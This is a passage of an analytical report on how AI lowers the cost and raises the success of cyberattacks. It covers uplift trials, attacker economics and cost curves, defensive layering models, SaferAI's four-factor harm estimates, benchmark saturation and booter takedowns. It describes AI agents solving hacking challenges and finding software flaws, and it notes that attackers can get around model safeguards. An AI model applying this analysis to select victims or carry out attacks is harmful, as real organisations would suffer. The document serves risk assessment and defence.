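| Less time than an attacker has | Leaves out savings on longer work | Too high if attackers could finish later without AI; too low if they would learn to use AI better |
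| Less motive than an attacker has | Uncertain | Too high if AI mainly stops volunteers giving up |
| Equipment and materials supplied | Leaves out part of the bill | Too high if read as the ability to do the whole job |

Small samples make it easy to mistake "not significant" for "no effect", though they don't bias an estimate in either direction. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. They had planned for many more successes than they got. Rare success makes cost-lowering uplift even harder to measure, because a comparison of finishing times uses only the people who finish. Almost nobody finished RAND's harder attack chains, so there were almost no times to compare.

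Models go out of date faster than researchers can run trials. METR (2026) reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model.

RAND's trial became outdated even faster. By April 2026, a month before the results came out, public models could do what its participants could not. RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, using simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The participants had been given eight hours and chatbots from 2025. For anyone able to install the newer software, the ceiling was therefore far higher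 than the trial suggested, and reaching it cost very little.

The effect of motive is harder to judge. A volunteer may give up at the first obstacle, while a criminal who expects a large payment keeps going. If AI helps the volunteer mainly by keeping up morale, it would help the criminal less, and the trial would overestimate ceiling-raising uplift. But some real attackers also give up easily, and RAND advises companies to prepare for AI making attackers more persistent. A determined attacker might spend weeks learning to get better answers from a model, which few volunteers would do. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model.

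Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and their participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Outside the trial, someone who passed every task would still have to obtain a laboratory and materials and combine the tasks alone. These obstacles would be smaller for a trained group with its own laboratory, and the main question would be how much time AI saved. The laboratory trials at Los Alamos and by Hong and colleagues included only novices, so they do not measure that saving. METR says trials with expert teams would be harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit.

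## When cheaper attacks become more frequent attacks

If AI makes an attack five times cheaper, criminals can afford five times as many, but they may have no reason to carry out the extra attacks. They may already have more stolen passwords than they can use, or the people they haven't attacked yet may have too little worth stealing. Security researchers studied these limits long before language models could hack, mainly to explain why so many people with poor security are never harmed.

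### Attacker cost curves

An attacker cost curve shows how the total cost of an attack rises with the number of targets. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, uses the shape of this curve to divide profit-seeking attacks into two kinds. An attack is scalable if attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much:

*C*(2*N*) ≪ 2 × *C*(*N*)

where *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking *N* people. Mass phishing is scalable, because sending a second million emails adds very little to the bill. An attack is non-scalable if each victim takes separate effort, so that the cost rises in proportion to *N*. Researching each victim in order to write a personal message is non-scalable, and so is standing close enough to read someone's screen.

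Both kinds have to make money on average. Herley's condition is that the average gain per attack, counting the failures, must exceed all the costs, including those of finding a suitable victim and turning access into cash. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *b* when it succeeds, attacking pays when

*p* × *b* > *c*

The hypothetical group that attacks small firms paid $10,000 per attempt and succeeded one time in ten, so it could profit only from firms that would pay more than $100,000. At $2,000 per attempt, it could profit from any firm that would pay more than $20,000.

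The same calculation shows how much better a firm's defences must become. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) models how attacking and defending strategies spread. In its model, attacking becomes unprofitable once the defender blocks more than 1 − *c*/*b* of attempts, where *c* is the cost of an attempt and *b* is the attacker's gain from a successful one. For a firm that would pay $100,000, this threshold rises from 90% at the old price of an attempt to 98% at the new one.

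A lower cost leads to more attacks only if the stage that became cheaper was the bottleneck, more targets are profitable at the new price, and the group can handle the extra successes. A group that can launder only two ransoms a year has no use for fifty attempts that would bring in five ransoms.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that there are few victims because an attack that works on one person can be unprofitable against a million. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

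There also aren't enough criminals for everyone to have a determined attacker. Herley points out that even if there were two million attackers, the two billion people then online would outnumber them by a thousand to one.

Scalable attacks, in which each extra victim costs the attacker almost nothing, already reach nearly everyone. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley as saying in a 2010 talk that in such cases "you attack everyone as often as possible". Making these attacks even cheaper would therefore add few new targets.

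Non-scalable attacks have more room to grow, because criminals save them for a few valuable victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that an attacker who puts effort into each victim has to earn more than average from each, and few people have that much to steal. If AI reduced that effort, criminals could also profit from less valuable victims.

Attackers would still have to find the profitable victims. Suppose a share *d* of the population would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs a share *T* of attacks to succeed. Herley shows that the attacker then needs a visible sign that is at least *T*/*d* times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. In his example, one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and one attack in 20 must succeed, so the sign must be 500 times as common. A positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as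 common among women who have breast cancer as among those who don't.

If attacks became ten times cheaper, the attacker would need only one success in 200, and the required ratio would fall from 500 to 50. It would fall further if the lower cost also made more people profitable to attack. But 50 is still more than three times the ratio a mammogram achieves, so even a large fall in cost could leave many profitable victims unharmed because criminals can't identify them.

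### Getting the money out

The difficulty of cashing out can limit a criminal business even when break-ins are easy. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit money mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on irreversibly. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, rather than stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft.

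Market prices support his argument. He reports that stolen bank logins sold for a fraction of a penny on the dollar, and that criminals could buy access to a thousand infected computers in developed countries for about $100 to $180. That is 10 to 18 cents per computer, so a model that could infect computers for free would save the buyer very little.

These prices are more than a decade old, but few others exist for single stages of a criminal attack. The Google experts who priced the stages of thirteen famous attacks stopped at the point where the attacker steals or destroys something, so their estimates leave out the cost of turning stolen data into money.

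Cashing out is less of an obstacle for ransomware, because the victim pays the criminals directly. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes this step as relatively cheap, since criminals can use existing tools to run the extortion. Attackers who don't want money don't need to cash out, and an attack can do enormous harm even if it makes no business sense. The 2017 WannaCry attack caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025).

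### Attackers who reuse what works

Criminals also leave most known software flaws alone. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) reports that 10% of the flaws accounted for 90% of attacks for most types of software.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this by assuming that criminals avoid unnecessary work. In their model, a criminal who attacks large numbers of ordinary computers pays a high one-off cost to build an exploit and almost nothing to keep using it. Income falls as people update their machines, and the criminal builds a new exploit only when the old ones no longer bring in enough. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best time to wait is

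*T** = (1/δ) × log(*C*/*r* − *M* × δ/(λ + δ))

Here *C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* is the income per machine, *M* is the number of extra machines the exploit would reach, λ is the rate at which people update their machines, and δ measures how strongly the criminal prefers money now to money later. A lower *C* shortens the wait. If the new exploit reaches no extra machines, each halving of its cost shortens the wait by the same amount.

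The researchers tested the model on attacks that Symantec's security software had recorded on more than a million computers. As they expected, criminals usually relied on one exploit per version of a program and preferred flaws that were easy to use. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. An earlier paper, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that criminals used an exploit for two years before replacing it.

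In one exception, criminals attacked two separate flaws in version 7 of Internet Explorer, and the code for the second exploit was little more than a rearranged copy of the first. This is a single case, but it fits the model's prediction that criminals will use more exploits when extra ones take almost no work to develop.

The evidence for the model is inconclusive. Allodi and colleagues estimate that it explains only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines under attack. They also acknowledge a rival explanation, that only a handful of people can write exploits and those people are short of time. They think competition among sellers in underground markets counts against this explanation, but their data can't rule it out.

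The effect of AI depends on which explanation is right. If criminals were limited by a lack of skill, a model that writes exploits would remove that limit, and new exploits could multiply quickly. If they had no need for new exploits, the same model would make much less difference until the old ones stopped working.

### Arguments that AI will bring more attacks

Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could change the shape of the cost curve as well as lower it. They use a simple formula for the value of an attack to a criminal:

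value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Criminals have had to choose between a generic attack on millions of people and a tailored attack on a few, because tailoring took human time. If a model can do the tailoring, criminals could send tailored attacks to many people and make more money from each than they would with a generic attack.

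Cheaper exploits could also make software with few users worth attacking. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have mostly ignored less widely used programs. Models make mistakes, but if those mistakes cause 10% of attempts to fail, the criminal loses only about 10% of the value.

This is a good argument that more targets would become profitable. It is less informative about cashing out, because the formula has no limit on how many victims a gang can handle. If a gang needs a person to negotiate each ransom, it can't profit from a million victims just because a model can break into their computers.

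Irregular focuses on a different limit, which it calls attacker scarcity. Few people could carry out a sophisticated attack, so defenders could plan for a small number of serious attempts. In Irregular's example, a fifty-person software firm would lose that protection if AI could do the skilled work. Irregular expects larger defenders to struggle first with the number of alerts, because human analysts can check only so many.

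Irregular is probably right that skilled labour was a bottleneck in sophisticated attacks, and models have since completed whole attacks on simulated networks. It is less clear that small firms are worth attacking. Herley's work suggests that criminals leave many people alone because there is too little to gain, and more skilled attackers wouldn't change that. Whether attacks become cheap enough to make small firms worthwhile targets depends partly on what those firms would pay, which Irregular doesn't estimate.

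Murphy and Stone are most worried about what they call trailing-edge organizations, which use old software, have too few security staff and install updates slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy to apply security updates within two weeks. Many such firms have escaped serious attacks, so they see little reason to spend more. Murphy and Stone expect AI to bring serious attacks to these firms by replacing human labour, helping less skilled attackers and making it harder for the police to identify those responsible. They also expect attackers to turn newly published flaws into working exploits sooner.

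Faster exploits may be a secondary danger for the firms that are slowest to install updates. Suppose attackers used to need 14 days to build an exploit after an update came out, and now need two (invented figures). A firm that takes 150 days to install the update was exposed for 136 days and is now exposed for 148, about 9% longer. A firm that takes 14 days goes from no exposure to 12 days. The change matters most to firms that used to update just in time. Slow firms were already easy targets, so most of their extra risk has to come from attackers having the time and money to attack more of them.

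In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI would affect each. He gives no single answer on which side AI will help. Much depends on how capable AI becomes and who can use it. If expert-level AI is widely available, small organisations could have skilled defenders they could never have hired, but many more attackers would have skills once limited to the most advanced groups. A cheap model may do better than a more capable one if the number of attempts decides the outcome, and the more capable model may have no advantage if the task is easy.

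AI can't speed up every stage of an attack. Lohn notes that thieves can't copy data faster than the network's bandwidth allows, and that attackers often work slowly on purpose to avoid detection. If one of these stages is the bottleneck, making the others cheaper won't produce many more attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* even estimates that current AI reduces the number of attacks in one espionage scenario.

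### When defence gets cheaper too

Defenders can also use AI, for example to check code, keep track of their machines and spot intruders. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, shows how modest improvements in defence could offset a huge increase in attacks. He considers a target with *n* layers of defence, each of which fails with probability *p*. If attackers make *N* independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

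*L* = 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)^*N*

which is roughly *N* × *pⁿ* when the chance is small. In one of Lohn's examples, each layer fails 43% of the time, but ten layers together keep the chance of a breach from five attempts to about one in a thousand. By the same formula, two more layers would more than offset a fivefold rise in attempts, and 17 more would offset a millionfold rise.

However, the layers have to fail independently, and in practice one stolen administrator's password might open several of them. Lohn also acknowledges that a web service exposed to the internet may have only a few layers.

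AI may also make each attempt better, which is much harder to offset. If *p* rises from 43% to 60% in the example with ten layers, each attempt's chance of a breach rises about 28-fold, which has about the same effect as 28 times as many attempts. In this model, a defender with many layers can cope with a large fall in attack costs more easily than with a moderate improvement in attackers' ability to get past each layer.

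Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so a layer stays broken once they get past it. Detection then becomes essential. In his example, a target has 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance of a breach is below 5%. Doubling the detection rate reduces that chance to about one in 100 million. Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn and that the defender repairs every broken layer after catching someone.

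*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) reports that faster response also matters more when attacks are cheap. In its model, the defender first decides how much to spend on discovery and on faster response, and the attacker then decides how much effort to make. At the lowest attack cost in the experiment, the defender did best by putting all the extra money into response. This made the defender's total cost 38% lower and the expected time under compromise 62% lower than when the defender could change only its spending on discovery.

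Better defences can give attackers a reason to spend more, though. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who use AI partly to wear down defences, so they gain more from AI when a target has more defences. Their extra spending could cancel some of the benefit of better defences.

Even if costs fell equally for attackers and defenders, the balance between them could shift. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 study by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that when both sides invest little, extra investment tends to help the attacker, who will probably find flaws the defender has missed. When both invest a lot, it helps the defender, who can eventually find nearly all the flaws. Cheap AI could therefore help a company like Google but leave a poorly defended firm worse off.

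Defenders have bottlenecks too. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says developers had a fix ready before its disclosure deadline for 96.9% of the zero-days it found. Firms often take longer to install a fix than developers take to write it, and a model that writes fixes faster doesn't speed up installation.

Equifax, a credit agency, learned of a serious flaw in March 2017 and updated most of its systems within days, but missed an old web application. Intruders began their attack through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Murphy and Stone think an AI system that kept track of Equifax's software could have found the forgotten application. But a company has to adapt such a system to its own network, and the firms that most need one often lack the staff to do it.

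## A published model that turns test scores into expected harm

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing the risks of AI, published a way to estimate how much harm a particular AI model would add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses the model's scores on two hacking tests to estimate economic damage in dollars per year.

SaferAI objects that most safety frameworks measure what a model can do but not the harm that would follow. A developer can then see that a model has crossed a threshold, but can't tell how much harm its safeguards prevent or whether that is enough.

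### Four factors multiplied together

For each type of attack, SaferAI calculates the expected annual harm as

*H* = *A* × *F* × *p* × *D*

where *A* is the number of attackers who try it, *F* is the number of attempts each makes per year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* is the damage from one success.

This is the earlier formula for expected harm, except that SaferAI splits the number of attempts into *A* and *F* to see whether AI brings in new attackers or lets existing ones attack more often. Cost-lowering uplift should raise *F*. A rise in *A* is harder to classify, because the new attackers may have lacked the skill to attack before, or may have had it but found the attack unprofitable.

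The chance of success is itself a product. The researchers divide each attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour called MITRE ATT&CK, and multiply the chances of getting through each step once the previous one has worked:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

An attack whose four steps work 80%, 50%, 50% and 50% of the time succeeds 10% of the time. If AI raises one of the 50% steps to 75%, the attack succeeds 15% of the time.

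The researchers first estimated every factor assuming AI gives attackers no significant help, mostly using data from before criminals widely used AI. They then estimated how the factors would change if every attacker in the scenario used AI and no safeguard stopped them. A developer with good safeguards could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets past them, but SaferAI left that factor out because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards on leading models.

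### From a test score to a dollar figure

SaferAI considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took. *BountyBench* (2025) has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards to the people who reported them. Reward size was a poor guide to difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank these tasks and a human expert check part of the ranking.

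The calculation summarises a model's ability on each benchmark by the hardest task it can solve. Each factor depends on one of the two benchmarks. A factor about exploiting flaws, for example, usually depends on BountyBench. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, although several of the scenarios begin with a fraudulent email.

No data show how a benchmark score changes the number of ransomware gangs or their chance of success, so the researchers asked experts. A typical question was how likely a given kind of attacker would be to complete a given step with a model that could solve every Cybench task up to a particular difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and made a second set of estimates.

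This takes a lot of work. One scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts and nine took part, all working on a single scenario about a ransomware attack on a small firm. According to SaferAI's later summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, that scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked all the model's estimates for implausible values.

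A simulation combines the experts' estimates. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible annual harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the same procedure for AI risks in general.

### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

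SaferAI reports three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the ratio already described, *p* with AI / *p* without AI. Volume uplift is about the number of attacks:

volume uplift = (*F* × *A* with AI) / (*F* × *A* without AI)

Volume uplift is 5 for the hypothetical group that goes from ten attempts on small firms to fifty, so it captures the change that efficacy uplift misses. It would also be 5 if the group kept making ten attempts and four similar groups joined in. The first case is cost-lowering uplift, and the second is ceiling-raising uplift if the new groups could not have carried out the attack before. One has to look at *A* and *F* separately to tell the cases apart.

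None of the formulas includes the cost of an attack. If AI halved a gang's costs and the gang kept the savings as profit, both kinds of uplift would stay at 1. A cheaper attack affects the result only if the experts think criminals will respond to the lower cost, for instance by attacking more often. That is sensible in an estimate of harm, but a volume uplift of 1 doesn't show that attacks cost the same as before.

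Target uplift concerns whether attackers can move on to larger, richer and better-defended victims, so it comes closest to measuring new reach. SaferAI has no formula for it. A ratio needs a starting value above zero, and some combinations of attacker and victim don't have one. SaferAI's example is unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no such attacks happen today, an expert would have to estimate how many there would be with AI, which is much harder than estimating how much an existing number would grow.

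The researchers compared pairs of scenarios in which the same kind of attacker targets either a small victim or a large one. In the ransomware pair, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small firms but hardly increased the number targeting large ones, so there was no clear sign of target uplift. In the other pair, on sabotage of electricity companies, the number of attackers rose more for large companies than for small ones, mainly with AI more capable than that of 2025. But successful attacks on large companies increased less than those on small ones.

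The choice of scenarios also makes ceiling-raising uplift harder to detect. SaferAI excluded combinations it considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, but these are the kind of attacks that such uplift could make possible. The researchers also accept that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method. Their model is therefore better at estimating how much more often, or how much more successfully, people will carry out attacks that already exist.

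### Results for nine scenarios

With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected harm with AI | Chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing to redirect a company's payments | Higher | Higher |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords | Higher | Not higher |
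| One to three people with about $10,000 | Theft of passwords for sale | Higher | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Denial of service | Higher | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware, small firm | Higher | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware, large company | Lower | Higher |
| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher | Higher |
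| Leading state-level hackers | Sabotage of a much larger electricity company | Higher | Higher |
| Top cyber unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker | Lower | Not higher |

Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase in harm. Otherwise, the results showed no clear pattern by attacker skill, so they don't support a general claim that AI helps novices more than experts, or the reverse.

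In the scenario with bought passwords, AI raised the number of attacks more than in almost any other scenario but did not make each attack more likely to succeed. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would have found no cause for concern. With AI, ransomware attacks on large companies became more likely to succeed, but expected harm fell, partly because the simulated experts expected smaller ransoms.

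Each of the four factors contributed a great deal to the added harm in some scenarios and little in others. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, identifies the development of exceptionally powerful exploits for widely used software as the main bottleneck for self-spreading malware like WannaCry. The two findings are compatible, since one factor can dominate in a particular kind of attack without dominating in all of them.

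Bottlenecks can also move as AI improves. In the scenario that human experts estimated, ransomware gangs without AI were more likely to fail at gaining higher permissions on a machine than at spreading to other machines. With the AI of late 2025, they were more likely to fail at spreading. A test designed around the old bottleneck would not measure the step that now limits the attack.

### Do existing attackers attack more often?

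To find out how much each factor contributed, SaferAI used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. Because the four factors multiply, a factor's share reduces to

share = log(value with AI / value without AI) / sum of the absolute logs for all four factors

In an invented example, AI doubles the number of attackers, raises each one's attempts by half, makes each attempt 2.5 times as likely to succeed and leaves the damage per success unchanged. The higher chance of success then accounts for about 45% of the increase in expected harm, the number of attackers for 34% and attempts per attacker for 20%.

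In SaferAI's results, attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor. This is evidence against one route to more frequent attacks, in which existing criminals each attack more often. Attacks could still multiply because more people carry them out, so the finding doesn't rule out the view, which Google DeepMind's researchers took in 2025, that AI mainly adds speed and scale. In the invented example, the chance of success is the largest single factor, rising 2.5-fold, but the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker together triple the number of attacks.

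The evidence is also weak, because language models made most of the estimates. SaferAI compared these simulated experts with human experts on the small-firm ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. If humans expected attempts to triple, an estimate 70% lower would mean predicting a 10% fall.

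The simulated experts would probably underestimate the number of attackers and the damage per attack too, so this bias alone can't explain why attempts ranked below those factors. The bias matters more where the chance of success ranked first, because the simulated experts did not underestimate probabilities in the same way.

Their explanations for the low figures were that attacking more often would increase the risk of arrest and that criminals lacked the infrastructure for it. Both limits are plausible, like the shortage of people to launder stolen money. However, a language model generated both the guesses and the reasons for them, so the reasons add no independent evidence about what criminals would do.

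The human experts also disagreed with each other, far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Quantities may have varied more partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attacks has no such limit. One expert, apparently by mistake, gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the value without AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

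Multiplying the factors compounds these differences, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the published results for those scenarios are much too low. SaferAI can't check this because it has human estimates for only one scenario.

### Why AI sometimes lowers the estimate

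It may seem odd that AI could reduce the harm from espionage or from ransomware against large companies. SaferAI gives two reasons.

In the simulated experts' estimates, the AI of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. All four factors fell in the espionage scenario. The expected effects were small, but they compound because the factors are multiplied together. If each factor fell by 10%, expected harm would fall by about 34%.

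The experts in Meta's hacking trial may have had the same problem. But attackers can stop using a tool once they find that it hinders them, so AI is unlikely to make them much worse off for long.

The other reason comes from the way the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. SaferAI calculates the average of a quantity from its lowest value *a*, its most likely value *m* and its highest value *b*:

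average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose a group without AI makes at least 10 attacks a year, most likely 20 and at most 90, with an average of 30. For a group with AI, a simulated expert leaves the lowest and most likely values unchanged but gives 30 as the highest. The average falls by a third, to 20, even though the most likely number of attacks is the same.

According to SaferAI, this happened in several scenarios. The baseline ranges often included a small chance of very high values, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges. The method therefore produced at least part of the negative uplift, so the result doesn't show that AI makes spies less dangerous.

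### Models have nearly outgrown both tests

SaferAI estimated harm at two levels of AI performance. The lower level was the best published performance as of October 2025. At the higher level, which SaferAI calls "saturated", AI can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Estimated harm was significantly higher at the saturated level, and the estimates were more uncertain.

Models have since reached or come close to that level.

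| Benchmark | SaferAI's input, October 2025 | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 55% | 100% |
| BountyBench (finding flaws) | 12.5% | 59% to 67% for general-purpose agents, 96% for a specialised system |

The Cybench score comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 100%, and Anthropic now considers the test saturated.

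*Co-RedTeam* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that scored 20% on BountyBench, the best result before the summer of 2026. *Antiproof* (2026), from July, reports much higher scores. General-purpose coding agents found 27 to 31 of 46 flaws, with 30 minutes per target. The researchers' own system, which uses conventional code analysis to decide where a language model should look, found 44.

These figures aren't directly comparable with SaferAI's 12.5%, because *Antiproof* counts 46 flaws instead of 40 tasks and scores them differently. The flaws were also public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. To reduce that problem, *Antiproof* adds 20 flaws that attackers had exploited and that became public in 2025 or 2026, after some models' training cutoffs. The paper's specialised system found all 20 with GPT-5.5, while the general-purpose agents found 8 to 12.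 Memory may therefore explain some of the general-purpose agents' success on BountyBench, but it is less likely to explain the specialised system's.

The 12.5% may have been a low starting point even in 2025, because it measures only how often an agent finds a flaw. In the original *BountyBench* tests, custom-built agents that had to exploit a specific flaw succeeded 37.5% to 67.5% of the time. An attacker who already knew about a flaw could therefore have got more help from AI at the time than SaferAI's input suggests.

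SaferAI's saturated results are therefore a better guide to the models of late 2026 than its results for 2025. But the estimate stops rising once a model solves every task, so GPT-6.2 Astra would get much the same estimate as a weaker model that also solves them all. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Anthropic has begun to report harder tests, such as ExploitGym, for its newer models.

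SaferAI is working on adding other evidence, including cyber ranges and records of real incidents. Each new test requires new estimates of how its scores affect the four factors. At $10,000 per scenario, human estimates for all nine would cost about $90,000. Models might also become too capable for the new test as quickly as they did for the old ones.

### How far to trust the numbers

SaferAI calls its results illustrative and warns against using the exact figures for decisions without further validation. It considers the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which stage of an attack defenders should work on first. It published the figures so that experts could see exactly where they disagree. As a precedent, it cites a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. The American regulator partly rejected that study's figures four years later, but the study had found that minor faults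 contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident began with such minor faults.

In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader called Fabien questions whether multiplying narrow estimates is a good idea. He would show experts everything known about a new model and ask them directly how much damage it will do. Experts could then account for effects the formula leaves out. For instance, attacks might increase suddenly once they became very profitable, or victims might improve their defences as their losses grew. He argues that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, the formula only hides their disagreement.

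SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a broad question leads each expert to imagine a different scenario. But it accepts two of the criticisms, that the calculation assumes the factors are independent and that it assumes defences stay as they are.

The first assumption is a serious problem for estimating the effect of cheaper attacks. Criminals who start attacking smaller firms because attacks have become cheaper would make more attempts but do less damage with each success. A calculation that treats the number of attempts and the damage per success as independent could combine many more attacks with the damage typical of large victims, and so exaggerate the harm.

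Even so, an estimate of total harm alone would not show whether the extra harm came from more attackers, more attempts or better attacks. SaferAI would like to use both methods and correct the detailed estimates against the broad ones, but says it has lacked the time and money.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends using Bayesian networks, the kind of probability model SaferAI uses, to set limits on cyber risk. A threshold in dollars would also require a reliable estimate of current harm. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts it at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase could therefore mean between $20 billion and $200 billion of extra damage a year.

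SaferAI has not yet compared its estimates with real incidents. It plans to, but attackers rarely reveal how often they try and fail, and many victims don't report successful attacks.

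## What happened when attack tools became cheap and widely available

Over the past two decades, many attack tools that once only specialists could build have become available to buy, rent or download, a process researchers call commoditization. In some cases researchers counted the attacks that followed, and those counts are a firmer check on predictions about AI than experts' guesses. But these were not controlled experiments, and other things usually changed while the tools were getting cheaper.

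### Renting an attack for a few dollars

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which overload their targets. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and about $20 buys unlimited use. Customers need almost no skill. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions teenagers who disrupt online exams at school and gamers who knock opponents offline. Booters carry out hundreds of thousands of attacks a year, according to earlier research cited in the paper.

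Most of these attacks last only five to ten minutes. They can overwhelm a home connection or an unprotected server but are often too weak to shut down a major site. So booters gave many people an ability they hadn't had before, which led to a large number of mostly minor attacks.

Police operations against booters let researchers test what happens when cheap attack tools become harder to get. If easy access causes attacks, closing the websites should reduce them. In December 2022, the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Vu and colleagues compared four sets of records.

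| Source of the count | Attacks per week before | Attacks per week after |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy machines | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot, another network of decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Netscout, a network security company (the type of attack booters usually sell) | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| The booters' own claims | 55 million | 45 million |

The booters claim far more attacks than anyone else observes, so their figures are useful only for the trend. Vu and colleagues put the worldwide fall at 20% to 40%. The takedown may have caused only part of this, because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway, and two of the four sources had also recorded a significant drop a year earlier, when there was no takedown. But Netscout recorded no significant change in the types of attack that booters are less likely to sell, which suggests that the takedown did have an effect.

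After police seized the web addresses of 48 booters (websites that sell denial-of-service attacks), the number of attacks fell for about six weeks at most. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Their new websites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, yet the number of attacks recovered, probably because customers found other services or other methods. When police seized another 13 addresses in May 2023, every booter affected returned and the number of attacks barely changed. An earlier operation against 15 sites in December 2018 had also reduced attacks for only a few weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) likewise found only a temporary reduction.

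Making the tool harder to get reduced attacks, but only until someone replaced it. Persuading customers not to buy may have worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that using them was a crime. The advertisements cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, though the effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended. The risk of arrest apparently deterred some customers more than a price of a few dollars did.

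### Exploit kits after the Blackhole arrest

An exploit kit is a ready-made package for attacking people's computers through flaws in their web browsers. Blackhole was the leading kit of the early 2010s, and criminals who couldn't write exploits could rent it for about $500 a month. Its author kept it up to date, so he did the skilled work once for all his customers.

Russian police arrested him in October 2013. Blackhole stopped receiving updates and soon fell out of use. Some of its customers moved to rival kits, and others went back to sending malicious email attachments. By 2015 a kit called Angler was dominant. It disappeared in 2016, around the time of further arrests in Russia.

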